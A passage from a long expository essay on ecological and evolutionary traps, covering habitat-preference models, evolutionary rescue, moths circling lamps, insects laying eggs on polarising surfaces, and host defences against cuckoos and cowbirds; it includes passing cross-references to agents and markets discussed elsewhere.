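The most common shortcut, in 18 of the papers, was to treat the density of animals or nests as a sign of preference. Density can mislead because dominant animals may drive weaker ones out of the habitat they all prefer and into poor habitat, which then fills up. Better evidence comes from choice experiments, or from seeing which territories migrating birds take first and whether they return to them. Five of the studies compared predation in different places using artificial nests, so they could not measure preference, because no bird had chosen the sites.

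Three of the five successful studies had replicated designs and so provided strong evidence. They covered dragonflies that prefer crude oil to water, mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt, and the buntings. The other two, on blackcaps in tree plantations and longspurs in fields of a non-native plant, compared habitats without replication.

Robertson and Blumstein later searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. The 43 papers covered 100 species, about half of which were threatened, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals in general. Traps may have endangered the threatened species, but researchers may also have found the traps because they were already studying rare animals.

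Strong evidence of a trap does not show that selection has failed to remove the preference. Most field studies measure the preference's harm over a short period. This is relevant to the third condition, but it does not show whether the preference is becoming rarer. Robertson and Hutto add that a choice with poor results in one period can still be the best over a lifetime, for example if the safest nest sites vary from year to year. In that case, selection would not act against the preference.

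### Crowding and decline

Long records are scarce, so most claims about how traps affect populations rest on models. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) simulated migratory birds in a landscape with room for about 1,000. Each bird inherited its parent's habitat preference with a small random error. After 20 years, the simulation either degraded the best habitat or turned unused land into a poor habitat that looked like the best one. The two traps were equal in size and quality.

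A century later, some populations had died out, some persisted while still preferring the trap, and others had escaped by losing the preference. Extinction was more likely when the best habitat had deteriorated. When the trap was new, some of the best habitat remained. This kept the population going but also weakened selection against the preference, so birds that preferred the trap could persist.

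The outcome depended most on how strong the preference was at the start and how accurately offspring inherited it. Very accurate inheritance worsened the outcome because it left little variation in preference for selection to act on.

Crowding can disguise a trap. In the model, each territory holds one bird, so later arrivals must take what is left. If a share *A* of the vacant territories is in the trap, and *g* is the chance that a bird would choose the trap if both habitats were equally available, the bird settles in the trap with probability

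*Ag* / (*Ag* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *g*)).

A bird with *g* = 0.8 settles in the trap 80% of the time when half the vacant territories are there, but only 31% of the time when the trap is nearly full and supplies a tenth of the vacancies. Suppose each bird in the trap leaves 0.9 birds the following year, counting itself if it survives, and each bird in good habitat leaves 1.07. The population then grows by about 2% a year with 31% of its birds in the trap, and shrinks by about 7% a year with 80% there.

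A crowded population may therefore do well because most of its members cannot get the territory they want. If a hard winter reduces their numbers, a larger share of the survivors can settle in the trap, which shrinks the population further. Biologists call it an Allee effect when a population grows more slowly as it becomes smaller. This effect can push a population below the critical threshold described in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*.

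Some models also predict a critical amount of trap habitat. In Donovan and Thompson's model, migratory songbirds were likely to die out locally once traps made up more than 30% of the available habitat. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, tested whether such thresholds appear in a metapopulation, a set of local populations connected by movement. They compared 2,688 simulated metapopulations with and without traps, and let patches vary continuously in size, quality and position.

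Traps did the most harm when they were common and attractive and greatly reduced fitness. The harm increased with the proportion of traps, and Hale and colleagues found no threshold, so the 30% figure may reflect the earlier model's simpler landscape. Animals that travelled widely suffered more, perhaps because they met more traps. In rare cases, a trap that reduced fitness only slightly helped animals by serving as a stepping stone between good patches.

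Many animals prefer habitat like the one they grew up in. In the simulations, this usually made traps less harmful, because good habitat produces more young and those young look for similar places. Early experience can thus partly substitute for selection without any genetic change. However, the inherited rules for choosing habitat did not evolve in this model, so it measures the damage that traps cause before selection has had time to act.

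### The race between adaptation and extinction

A population caught in a trap may still recover if it adapts before it becomes too small, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. Holt and Gomulkiewicz, in *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, describe it as a race between adaptation and population decline. Selection raises average fitness in each generation, but numbers keep falling until the average animal leaves at least one surviving offspring, so the size of a population that recovers follows a U-shaped curve over time.

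Their model follows one inherited trait, which could be the strength of a preference. Let δ (no longer the agent's estimate) be the distance between the population's average trait and the best value in the new environment. The number of surviving offspring per animal is

*W* = *Ŵ* exp(−δ²/(2(*V* + ω))),

where *Ŵ* is the number when the average trait is ideal, *V* is the variance of the trait, and ω is larger when deviations cost less. Each generation multiplies δ by

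*k* = 1 − *h*²*V*/(*V* + ω).

Here *h*² is heritability, the degree to which offspring inherit their parents' differences. If it is near zero, *k* is near 1 and the population hardly adapts.

The table applies these formulas to a population of 10,000 with *Ŵ* = 1.1, *V* = 1, ω = 9 and an initial δ of 2.5. The population at first falls by about 20% per generation.

| Heritability *h*² | Generations of decline | Lowest population |
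|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 3,245 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 1,148 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 51 |

The formula predicts an eventual recovery in all three cases, but it allows fractions of animals and leaves out chance. A few bad years could easily wipe out a real population of 51. If the population had started at 1,000, the lowest figure in the last row would be five.

A more harmful trap strengthens selection against the preference, which removes it faster, but it also shrinks the population faster. Holt and Gomulkiewicz point out that the populations under the strongest selection are most at risk of extinction. The third and fifth conditions for removal therefore conflict. In simulations that included chance deaths, even large populations often died out after a severe enough change. Populations with more offspring per pair or more new mutations could survive more severe changes.

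Animals might also escape by getting better at living in the trap, without losing their preference for it. But leaving more offspring than their neighbours may not be enough. Suppose ten animals arrive in a poor habitat each generation and each animal there leaves only 0.5 offspring. The population settles at 20. A mutant that leaves 0.9 offspring does far better than its neighbours, but its descendants still die out, while new arrivals keep replacing the others. Holt and Gomulkiewicz show that a rare mutation can spread in such a habitat only if its carriers leave more than one offspring each. In a very harsh habitat, that requires one large improvement, which is less likely to arise than a small one.

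Immigrants also help the population by keeping it alive and bringing new genetic variants. In one set of simulations, populations with immigrants eventually adapted to a change that wiped out most isolated populations. But immigrants from the old habitat then kept the adapted populations slightly short of the best trait value.

### Learning as a way out

Animals can also change their behaviour within a lifetime. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer et al., 2005) discusses learning alongside evolution as a way for native species to respond to invaders. Nearly all animals can learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor et al., 2019) argues that the mistakes behind traps are often hard to correct by experience. To learn from a mistake, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and connect that result with what it did.

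Some traps allow only one mistake. A sufficiently poisonous cane toad kills a predator before it can learn to avoid toads, and an insect that lays all its eggs in one place has no second chance. In other cases, the animal leaves before it could see the result. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so the mother never finds out if the pond dries up early and the tadpoles die.

Even when feedback arrives, it can mislead. If a food source has always been unreliable from day to day but good on average, an animal may treat a run of bad results as ordinary bad luck and keep returning long after the source has become permanently bad. The opposite mistake, avoiding something that is now safe or useful, can last even longer, because an animal that never tries it gets no evidence about it.

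Learning works better when the first mistake is survivable and resembles the later danger. Northern quolls, small marsupial predators, can learn to avoid large cane toads, which would kill them, after a bad experience with a small one. A quoll that learns in time may leave as many offspring as one that was never attracted to toads. Learning can therefore protect a population while weakening selection against the inherited attraction, so the next generation has to learn to avoid toads again.

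Experience can even create a trap. Gannets, which are large seabirds, learn to follow fishing boats and eat the fish that crews throw away. These fish are an easy meal for the adults but poor food for their chicks. Each trip rewards the parent, so the habit grows stronger with experience.

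## Insects at artificial lights

Moths circling a lamp are probably the most familiar example of animals misled by a cue. Film of their flight suggests that the lamp interferes with their steering, which may be harder for selection to change than a preference. If light attracts them, as the usual explanation holds, selection should favour moths that find it less attractive. Some water insects, however, do prefer a surface that kills their eggs.

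### How a lamp traps a moth

Biologists had proposed four main explanations for why insects gather at artificial lights. Insects might fly to a light as they would to a gap in the leaves, mistake it for the moon they navigate by, seek its heat, or lose their way because it blinds them. Hardly anyone had measured the flights precisely enough to choose between these explanations. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) did so in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, using pairs of high-speed cameras in Costa Rica and motion capture in a laboratory.

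Their explanation starts with how insects tell which way is up. An insect can't easily feel gravity while it is accelerating and turning. Most flying insects instead keep their backs towards the brightest region they can see, a reflex called the dorsal light response. For most of the history of insect flight that region has been the sky, even at night, so the reflex works as long as nothing nearby is brighter than the sky.

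Near a lamp, the reflex tips the insect over. The insect's wings push it forwards and towards its back, so tilting also makes it turn. If the lamp is to one side, the insect banks towards it and circles. If the lamp is behind, the insect pitches up, climbs steeply and stalls. If the insect flies over the lamp, it turns upside down and dives.

Fabian and colleagues looked for these three patterns in 477 field videos of insects from ten orders, using ultraviolet lamps in several positions.

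| Lighting | Videos | Share showing none of the three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 93% |
| Bulb facing down | 125 | 2% |
| Hanging tube | 127 | 6% |
| Bulb facing up | 83 | 17% |
| Tube lighting a white sheet on the ground | 46 | 9% |
| Tube lighting a white sheet overhead | 55 | 85% |

The two sheets are the best evidence against simple attraction. When the glowing sheet was overhead, insects flew along underneath it, much as they would under an open sky. Insects attracted to light should have flown up to the sheet and gathered there. When the sheet was on the ground, insects turned upside down in 42 of the 46 videos, and many crashed.

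Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that sorting videos by eye is somewhat subjective, so they also measured the tilt directly. They glued small reflective markers to the backs of moths and dragonflies and tracked 538 flights in a tent two metres wide. The insects flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp. On a scale from −1 (back turned away from the lamp) to 1 (back turned straight towards it), the four kinds of insect scored between 0.79 and 0.84. With the lamp off, common darter dragonflies scored 0.17.

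Another experiment tested the moon theory, which holds that an insect mistakes a lamp for the moon and tries to keep it on the same side of its body. The researchers waited until an insect was circling one lamp, then switched that lamp off and a second one on. In 25 of the 37 videos in which the insect moved to the second lamp, it began circling in the opposite direction. Simulated insects whose only rule was to tilt their backs towards the lamp reproduced all three patterns and stayed close to it. Without that rule, they flew away.

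These results apply to the last few metres of a moth's approach. Fabian and colleagues know of only one experiment that tracked moths to a lamp over a longer distance. In that experiment, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from the lamp ended their flight there. Lamps may therefore mostly catch passing insects, although navigation errors could bring some from further away. It is also unclear why insects don't tilt towards the moon.

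A moth thus circles a lamp because the light confuses its sense of which way is up, rather than because it craves the light. A lamp may therefore not meet the standard for an evolutionary trap, which requires proof of a preference. A moth that liked lamps less would still circle them. To escape, it would need another way of finding the vertical, eyes less sensitive to lamplight, or a habit of flying where there are no lamps. A mutation that removed the reflex would probably do more harm than the lamps do, because the reflex helps keep the insect upright on every flight.

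Vinegar flies (*Drosophila*) flew normally above an ultraviolet lamp, and so did three oleander hawkmoths, which kept their bodies nearly level. Some species must therefore be able to fly without the flaw. However, outdoor lamps readily catch oleander hawkmoths, so their resistance may depend on the moth's state or the light's wavelength.

### Moths from brightly lit towns

A moth at a lamp is not feeding or mating, and predators can find it easily. If towns have been lit for long enough, selection might already have reduced moths' attraction to light there. Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations*, tested this with the spindle ermine moth. They collected young caterpillars in Switzerland and France, some from towns that had been brightly lit for decades and some from dark countryside, and raised them under the same conditions. They then released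 the adults at one end of a cage nearly six metres long with a light trap at the other end and counted the moths caught after eight hours.

Moths from the towns responded 30% less strongly to the lamp. According to Scientific American's *Moths in Cities Don't Flock to Bright Lights*, nearly all of the 320 country moths flew to it, but only about two thirds of the 728 town moths did. Since the moths had grown up under the same light, Altermatt and Ebert inferred that the difference was genetic. *Light exposed moths can't find the flame*, a summary of the experiment, reports that females were much less likely than males to end up in the trap.

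The cage test can't distinguish a moth that ignores the lamp from one that hardly flies, because both stay out of the trap. Scientific American reports that the town moths that escaped had mostly stayed near their starting point, which is consistent with either explanation. Altermatt and Ebert expected a weaker response to light to come with reduced mobility.

Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, looked for physical signs of reduced mobility in 680 of the same moths, which the original researchers had kept in a freezer. The moths came from five urban and six rural populations. Urban males had wings 3.9% smaller in area than those of rural males. Urban females had wings about 2% narrower than those of rural females, and there was weaker evidence that their wings were also smaller in area. Females with smaller wings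 had also been less likely to fly into the trap.

The difference in wing area between town and country moths is clearest in males, but the link between small wings and a weak response to light is clearest in females and could be due to chance in males. A 2–4% difference in wing size might explain only part of a 30% drop in response. Van de Schoot and colleagues could not measure the moths' eyes, so duller vision may also have contributed.

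If small wings are the explanation, town moths may have kept the faulty reflex and only become less likely to meet a lamp. A town moth that flew past a lamp might circle it as long as a country moth would. Filming both kinds at close range, as Fabian and colleagues did with other species, could show whether it does.

Because they fly less, town moths may meet fewer mates, pollinate fewer plants and seldom colonise new sites. Males with smaller wings carry more weight per unit of wing area, which makes them less manoeuvrable. Populations that exchange fewer moths are also more exposed to random genetic change. Altermatt told Scientific American that the adaptation probably can't make up for the damage done by light pollution. Mobility and exposure to lamps are correlated traits, so selection against one also reduces the other. The same difficulty can arise with competing AI agents.

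Light may not be the main cause of the change. Spindle trees in a town are likely to be scattered, and a moth that leaves one patch may never find another, so selection could favour staying put even in a dark town. It is also uncertain how much of the difference is genetic. The caterpillars had hatched outdoors and were in their second stage of growth when the researchers collected them, so their mothers' condition or their own first days could have affected them. Van de Schoot and colleagues propose raising two generations in the laboratory to separate these influences.

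The ermine moth is therefore good evidence for the first condition for removal, that better variants exist, at least if avoiding the trap is a good measure of avoiding real lamps. The resistance is probably inherited, but this has not been proven, and it may be tied to how much the moths move. There is good evidence that flying to lamps harms nocturnal insects in general, but the experiment did not compare how many offspring the two kinds of moth left in towns.

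Other moths have not adapted in the same way to other effects of artificial light. Caterpillars of the latticed heath, for example, use day length to decide whether to enter winter dormancy. Dim light at night makes many of them develop straight into adults instead, and according to the University of Oulu, these moths can't breed successfully in autumn or survive the winter. Despite this severe harm, *Dim light pollution prevents diapause induction in urban and rural moths* (2023) found no sign that urban populations had adapted. Variants that resist the effect may not have arisen there, or dim light may be too recent or too patchy to have favoured them.

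*Experimental study on the impact of continuous and dynamic artificial light* (Van De Schoot, Lonnoy and colleagues, 2025) found no evolved response to light pollution in caterpillars of two more species. But artificial light either had no effect on their development or improved it, so selection had no harm to reduce.

### Water insects that breed on asphalt

Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Water is the main natural source of such light on the ground, and many insects that breed in fresh water use it to find where to lay their eggs. Natural water polarises about 30–80% of the light it reflects. Asphalt, glass, car bodies and solar panels can polarise almost all the light they reflect, which makes them a supernormal stimulus for these insects.

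In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) report seeing six species of mayfly mate above a road near Budapest and lay their eggs on it, although a creek ran a few metres away. Each female lays a packet of 6,000–9,000 eggs, all of which die on the asphalt. To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road. At the peak of one evening's swarm, 166 mayflies landed within 30 seconds on a ten-centimetre square of shiny black plastic, and none landed on equal areas of white plastic or aluminium foil.

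The black plastic reflected strongly polarised light, unlike the other test sheets. Darkness alone did not attract the mayflies, since almost none came to matt black cloth, and temperature did not explain their choice, since the sheets were equally warm. Unlike a moth circling a lamp, a mayfly that lays its eggs on a road has chosen a bad site using a rule that normally works.

This rule seems to be widespread. In *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018) set out trays of salad oil beside five rivers in New York State. The trays ranged from white to black and polarised between 16% and 99% of the light they reflected. The researchers caught 6,720 flies, with enough from seven families to analyse. All seven families were generally most attracted to trays that polarised light more strongly than natural water does.

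Flies probably prefer asphalt because no natural surface polarised light more strongly than water. A preference for ever stronger polarisation therefore led them to water and did no harm until people built surfaces that exceeded the natural range. In principle, selection could remove this flaw and keep the useful part of the rule. A fly that refused any surface that polarised light more strongly than natural water would avoid asphalt and still find rivers. The preference for asphalt therefore looks easier to separate from a useful trait than the reflex that traps moths at lamps.

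The families differed in how strongly they responded. Non-biting midges had the steepest increase in preference and long-legged flies the shallowest. At ten metres from the river, long-legged flies and biting midges seemed to avoid the most polarised tray. But Robertson and colleagues point out that an evolved defence should work at every distance, and that selection for one would have been weak because the sites were in sparsely populated areas. They also cite earlier work on four mayfly species, one of which had an unusual pattern of preference that could protect it from the worst traps. Yellow fever mosquitoes use smell as well as polarised light to find water, which could give them another way to detect a mistake.

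Differences between species do not show that a single population contains inherited differences for selection to act on. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, came closer to testing the elimination argument by comparing four places in western Mexico, from a nature reserve to a town. They used the number of cars in satellite images, which ranged from 0 to 257, as a rough measure of artificial polarisation. If selection had worked against the preference, insects from places with more cars should have been less attracted to polarising surfaces without water.

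The researchers placed four metal trays beside the water at each site. Two were painted green and polarised about 80% of the visible light they reflected, while two had a shiny steel base and polarised about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry. Attraction to the trays differed little between the four places, and a statistical model without polarisation, water or location fitted the data about as well as any other.

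Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest three explanations. Selection may be weak because a dragonfly that visits the wrong surface can usually leave and breed elsewhere. Vulnerable insects may already have disappeared, leaving species that avoid such surfaces. Or dragonflies may rely on other signs of good habitat, such as depth, temperature or smell, and so seldom fall into the trap.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study had only one locality at each level of exposure, and none of the four most common species occurred at all four, so differences between species could mask evolution within a species. Only 136 insects visited the trays, and only six of them were female. Since females lay the eggs, the study provides little information about how much the preference reduces the number of offspring.

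The harm is much clearer for mayflies. Robertson and Horváth (2018) note in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* that the adults typically die without a second opportunity to reproduce. Selection against the preference would still be slow if only a small share of females laid their eggs on roads.

### Changing lights and shrinking populations

The earlier arithmetic gives an idea of how fast moths might adapt. Suppose that 95% of ermine moths in a town used to fly to lamps, that 67% do now, and that the change took 50 generations. The odds would have fallen from 19:1 to about 2:1. If there were only two types of moth, those that flew to lamps would have left about 4.4% fewer offspring than those that didn't. At the same rate, it would take roughly another 117 generations for their share to fall to 1%.

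Lighting can change a great deal in that time. Many towns are switching to LEDs, which produce a different mix of colours from older street lamps. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to pulses of light like those from passing cars. Pulses from one common type of cool white LED made the moths more likely to fly erratically or towards the light. Moths that had evolved to see less of an old lamp's light might have no protection against a new one, but moths that flew less would probably be safer near both.

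New lamps may also change which water insects are at risk. Robertson and Horváth compared LED, sodium and metal-halide lamps above trays of oil and caught almost 76,000 insects. Most of the aquatic families they analysed preferred some lamps to others. The colour of the unpolarised light mattered most, and only non-biting midges also responded to the colour of the polarised light. A defence against polarised surfaces in daylight might therefore be of little use to an insect that breeds near street lamps at night. The fourth condition, that selection outpaces change in the environment, is doubtful for both moths and water insects.

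Some populations may not last long enough to adapt. *Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* attributes the local extinction of an endangered giant water bug, *Lethocerus deyrolli*, to artificial light. It also cites an estimate that ten hectares of black plastic sheeting can kill a tonne of aquatic insects in one summer day. Street lamps can reduce local insect numbers, according to *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (2021). But Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the overall effect of polarising surfaces on insect populations remains unclear, so heavy losses at one site don't prove a wider collapse.

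Adaptation can make such declines harder to measure. Biologists often count moths with light traps, which catch fewer moths if the moths have evolved to fly less or avoid light. Van de Schoot and colleagues warn that this could explain part of the apparent decline in brightly lit regions, though the size of the error is unknown.

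## Birds that raise brood parasites

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. Unlike street lamps, which stay the same even if moths adapt to them, these parasites adapt to their hosts. If hosts become better at spotting foreign eggs, parasites with more convincing eggs leave more offspring, so the lure can improve along with the defence.

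*Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) estimates that about 1% of bird species breed only as brood parasites, and that the habit has evolved seven times. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes the best-known example, the common cuckoo. The female removes one egg from a nest, lays her own and leaves in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches before the host's and, when only a few hours old, pushes every other egg and chick out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, while it grows to six times their weight. They raise none of their own young from that nest, so the third condition for removal, that the flaw harms the agent, holds.

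### How a parasite chick gets fed

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers judge their chicks' hunger by both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together are a more accurate guide than either alone. A lone cuckoo shows only one mouth where a brood of warblers would show several. It makes up for this by calling much more intensely, and the hosts bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood.

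In an earlier experiment, which Davies also describes, the same three researchers put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests. The warblers fed these chicks less than they would have fed a cuckoo, so size alone does not explain how much food a cuckoo gets. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers fed the chicks as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

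Davies describes the cuckoo's call as an imitation of a brood. Kilner and colleagues conclude instead that the cuckoo exploits how hosts respond to signals, without copying the brood's whole display. On either account, relying on two signals didn't protect the warblers, because an excess of one could compensate for a lack of the other.

Some striking features of a parasite are not lures. *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Noble, Davies and colleagues, 1999) tested whether the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth was a supernormal stimulus, as biologists had often supposed, by reddening the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks. The parents gave them no more food than other chicks.

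The cuckoo also takes less food than its hosts could provide. Reed warblers can work harder for a time when researchers add chicks to their brood, but they feed a cuckoo at about the same rate as an average brood. Davies suggests that pushing them further may not benefit the cuckoo, because it would then depend on a feeding rate that its hosts can't sustain.

Cowbirds, the main brood parasites of the Americas, usually grow up alongside the hosts' chicks and must compete with them. Dearborn (1998) studied brown-headed cowbirds in the nests of indigo buntings and found no sign that they got food through new kinds of begging behaviour. The results suggest that bunting chicks could also get more food by exaggerating, although louder begging might attract predators. In a review, Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2002) concluded that cowbird chicks don't always manipulate their hosts successfully and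 that their begging can reflect how hungry they are. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that exaggerated begging calls reduced care in a host that parasites seldom use.

### The arms race over eggs

Hosts can sometimes avoid these losses by rejecting the parasite's egg before it hatches. In the 1980s, Davies and Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests. The warblers rejected 69% of models that looked unlike their own eggs, but only 3% of good imitations. They were more likely to reject a good imitation if it appeared at dawn, when they lay their own eggs, and they rejected all those that appeared before they had started laying. Seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest raised their rejection of good imitations to 56%.

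These results help explain how cuckoos lay. A real cuckoo lays an egg that resembles the warblers' own. She lays it in the afternoon, after the hosts have begun their clutch, and so quickly that they rarely see her.

The hosts' defences also seem to have evolved in response to cuckoos. Some small birds are unsuitable hosts because they nest in holes a cuckoo can't enter or feed their chicks on seeds, and these species rarely or never reject odd eggs. Among the species that cuckoos do use, those that are stricter about rejecting odd eggs tend to receive cuckoo eggs that look more like their own. British dunnocks, which reject no eggs, receive pale brown, spotted cuckoo eggs among their own plain blue ones.

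Each host defence can lead parasites to evolve a way around it. Feeney and colleagues describe how common cuckoos seem to have evolved a resemblance to hawks, which makes small birds less willing to mob them. Some hosts can tell cuckoos from hawks, and their neighbours learn from them to attack cuckoos. Cuckoos have in turn evolved more than one colour form, and the rarer form attracts less mobbing. Hosts have also evolved more varied eggs, which makes imitating one kind of egg less useful. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* (2023) reports that cuckoos respond by choosing nests where the eggs resemble their own.

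The fourth condition for removal, that selection works faster than the environment changes, is therefore hard for a host to meet. Some races of the common cuckoo have parasitized their hosts for 65,000–80,000 years, and some races of the greater honeyguide, an African parasite, have done so for about three million years. Exploitation can last far longer than the few hundred generations selection would need to remove a simple, modestly harmful flaw.

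However, any list of present-day hosts leaves out species that escaped parasitism. If a host rejects enough parasite eggs, the parasite may die out locally or switch to another species, and the former host then looks like a species that was never parasitized. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (2023) may describe such cases. All three buntings were very good at rejecting unfamiliar eggs, although cuckoos seldom used their nests. They may have kept this defence from a time when cuckoos used them more. Hosts could also disappear from the list by dying out, but Feeney and colleagues found no evidence yet that an arms race with a parasite had driven any host extinct.

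### Defences that have yet to spread

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The ornithologist Stephen Rothstein argued in 1975 that some of these hosts haven't had time to evolve a defence. Either no bird in the population has yet inherited a tendency to reject foreign eggs, or such birds exist but aren't yet the majority. This explanation, called evolutionary lag, fits the elimination argument well, because it treats acceptance as a mistake that selection will eventually correct.

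Selection against acceptance may be slow when parasites are rare. Suppose that cuckoos lay in 6% of nests, the average for British reed warblers in the 1980s. An accepting pair raises four young from an untouched nest and none from one with a cuckoo. A pair that always found the cuckoo's egg might save 2.5 young from a parasitized nest, because the cuckoo has removed one egg and the hosts break half an egg on average when they throw hers out. If these pairs never made mistakes, they would leave about 4% more young than accepting pairs. By the earlier arithmetic, they would take about 235 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 99%. If an equally harmful parasite used half of all nests, they would need only 19.

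This difference in speed may explain why fewer cowbird hosts than cuckoo hosts reject model eggs only some of the time. Cowbirds often parasitise a much larger share of nests than cuckoos do, so a defence should spread quickly once it appears, and few host species should be partway through acquiring it. Davies reports that 5 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected model eggs between about a quarter and three quarters of the time, compared with 17 of 58 cuckoo hosts. More cowbird hosts also accepted nearly all the eggs (53%, against 26% of cuckoo hosts). Many cowbird hosts may have met cowbirds only recently, since brown-headed cowbirds spread across North America in the last two centuries as farmers cleared the forests.

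Hosoi and Rothstein tested this by comparing old and new cowbird hosts. Davies considers their work perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag. Birds of grassland and scrub have lived with cowbirds for a long time, while forest birds mostly met them after people broke up the forests. The old hosts rejected parasitism more often, even after the researchers allowed for how many young each species loses to a cowbird. Among old hosts, but not new ones, species that lose more young also rejected more often, as one would expect if selection had adjusted the old hosts' defences.

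Direct observations of defences spreading are harder to interpret. Magpies in one part of Spain increased their rejection of model eggs by 28% in nine years, as the share of nests used by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60%. The increased rejection looks like rapid evolution, but individual birds may also have become more suspicious.

Reed warblers at Wicken Fen in England show how much behaviour can change without genetic change. Between 1985 and the mid-1990s, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% to between 2% and 6%, and the warblers' rejection of obvious model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. If rejection fell because an inherited accepting type replaced an inherited rejecting type, with one generation a year, rejecters would have had to leave about 17% fewer young than accepters every year for twelve years. Davies's figures imply a disadvantage of only about 10%, even with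 no cuckoos. Davies concludes that the birds were probably adjusting to the risk of parasitism.

*Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm 1999) found a similar pattern across four British reed warbler populations, which rejected more model eggs where cuckoos were more common. Experience seems to matter too. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that hosts change how they treat eggs after finding a parasite's egg in their nest. A host that accepts an egg this year may therefore already be able to reject one.

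### When accepting is the best policy

The main alternative to the lag explanation is that acceptance can be an equilibrium, in which a host that rejected more often would do no better. The biologist Arnon Lotem and others have argued that this can happen because a bird that throws out suspicious eggs will sometimes throw out its own.

A simple inequality shows the trade-off. Let *q* be the share of nests that contain a parasite's egg, *d* the chance that a host detects it, and *B* the number of young the host then saves. Let *e* be the chance of a false alarm in a nest without a parasite, and *C* the number of young a false alarm costs. Rejection pays if

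*q* × *d* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *C*.

The left side is the average gain from catching parasites, and the right side is the average loss from false alarms. With the invented values *d* = 0.5, *B* = 4, *e* = 0.1 and *C* = 1, rejection has a net benefit only if parasites use more than about 4.8% of nests. Better imitation by the parasite raises this threshold. If imitation lowers the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 20%.

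Davies and colleagues calculated the trade-off for reed warblers facing a parasitic egg that closely mimics their own. They estimated that a warbler trying to reject such an egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time. The table shows how many of its own eggs, on average, still have a chance of success under each policy.

| Policy | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 4 | 0 |
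| Try to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting therefore gains 1.75 eggs when the nest has a cuckoo egg and loses 0.4 when it doesn't. Davies puts the threshold above which rejecting is better at 19% of nests parasitized (17% without rounding). Cuckoos used 22% of the warblers' nests on the study sites in 1985, 9% in 1986, and about 6% across Britain. So accepting a good imitation was the better policy for most British reed warblers, and they accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

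The danger also depends on how many hosts resist. Takasu and colleagues modelled this in 1993 for a cuckoo that relies on a single host species. Cuckoos multiply at first because every host accepts their eggs. Birds that reject the eggs then spread, which reduces the number of cuckoos until rejection is no longer an advantage. The host population can settle into a mixture of accepting and rejecting birds, much as disciplined and rule-of-thumb traders coexist in Zhang's model of a financial market. Takasu later applied this reasoning to parasites that use many host species. If the species that suffer most start to reject eggs, the parasite becomes rarer and the remaining species may never need a defence.

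Young birds learn what their own eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a parasite's egg, the bird learns to accept that kind of egg too. A population that learns this way may never reach complete rejection, and Lotem found that younger birds were more likely to accept odd eggs. Some small-billed hosts can't remove a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest. Abandoning the nest may be worse if nest sites are scarce.

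The equilibrium view is better at explaining why hosts accept good imitations than why they accept eggs that look obviously foreign. Blue dunnock eggs should be easy to tell from spotted brown cuckoo eggs, so false alarms should be rare. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 and the other invented values unchanged, rejecting eggs would benefit dunnocks once cuckoos laid in 0.5% of nests. Yet dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, even though cuckoos lay in their nests about as often as in those of hosts that have evolved rejection. Lag seems the more likely explanation here, unless rejection harms dunnocks in some way that biologists haven't measured. Rothstein reached a similar conclusion about many cowbird hosts, for which acceptance looks like a mistake even after allowing for the likely harm from rejection.

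Davies expects that nature contains both host species held back by evolutionary lag and host species at equilibrium. The elimination argument has to account for both, because a species held back by lag should become harder to exploit if the parasite stays common, while one at equilibrium may remain exploitable indefinitely, even though its members compete and its flaw sometimes does them great harm.

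### Why most hosts accept a strange chick

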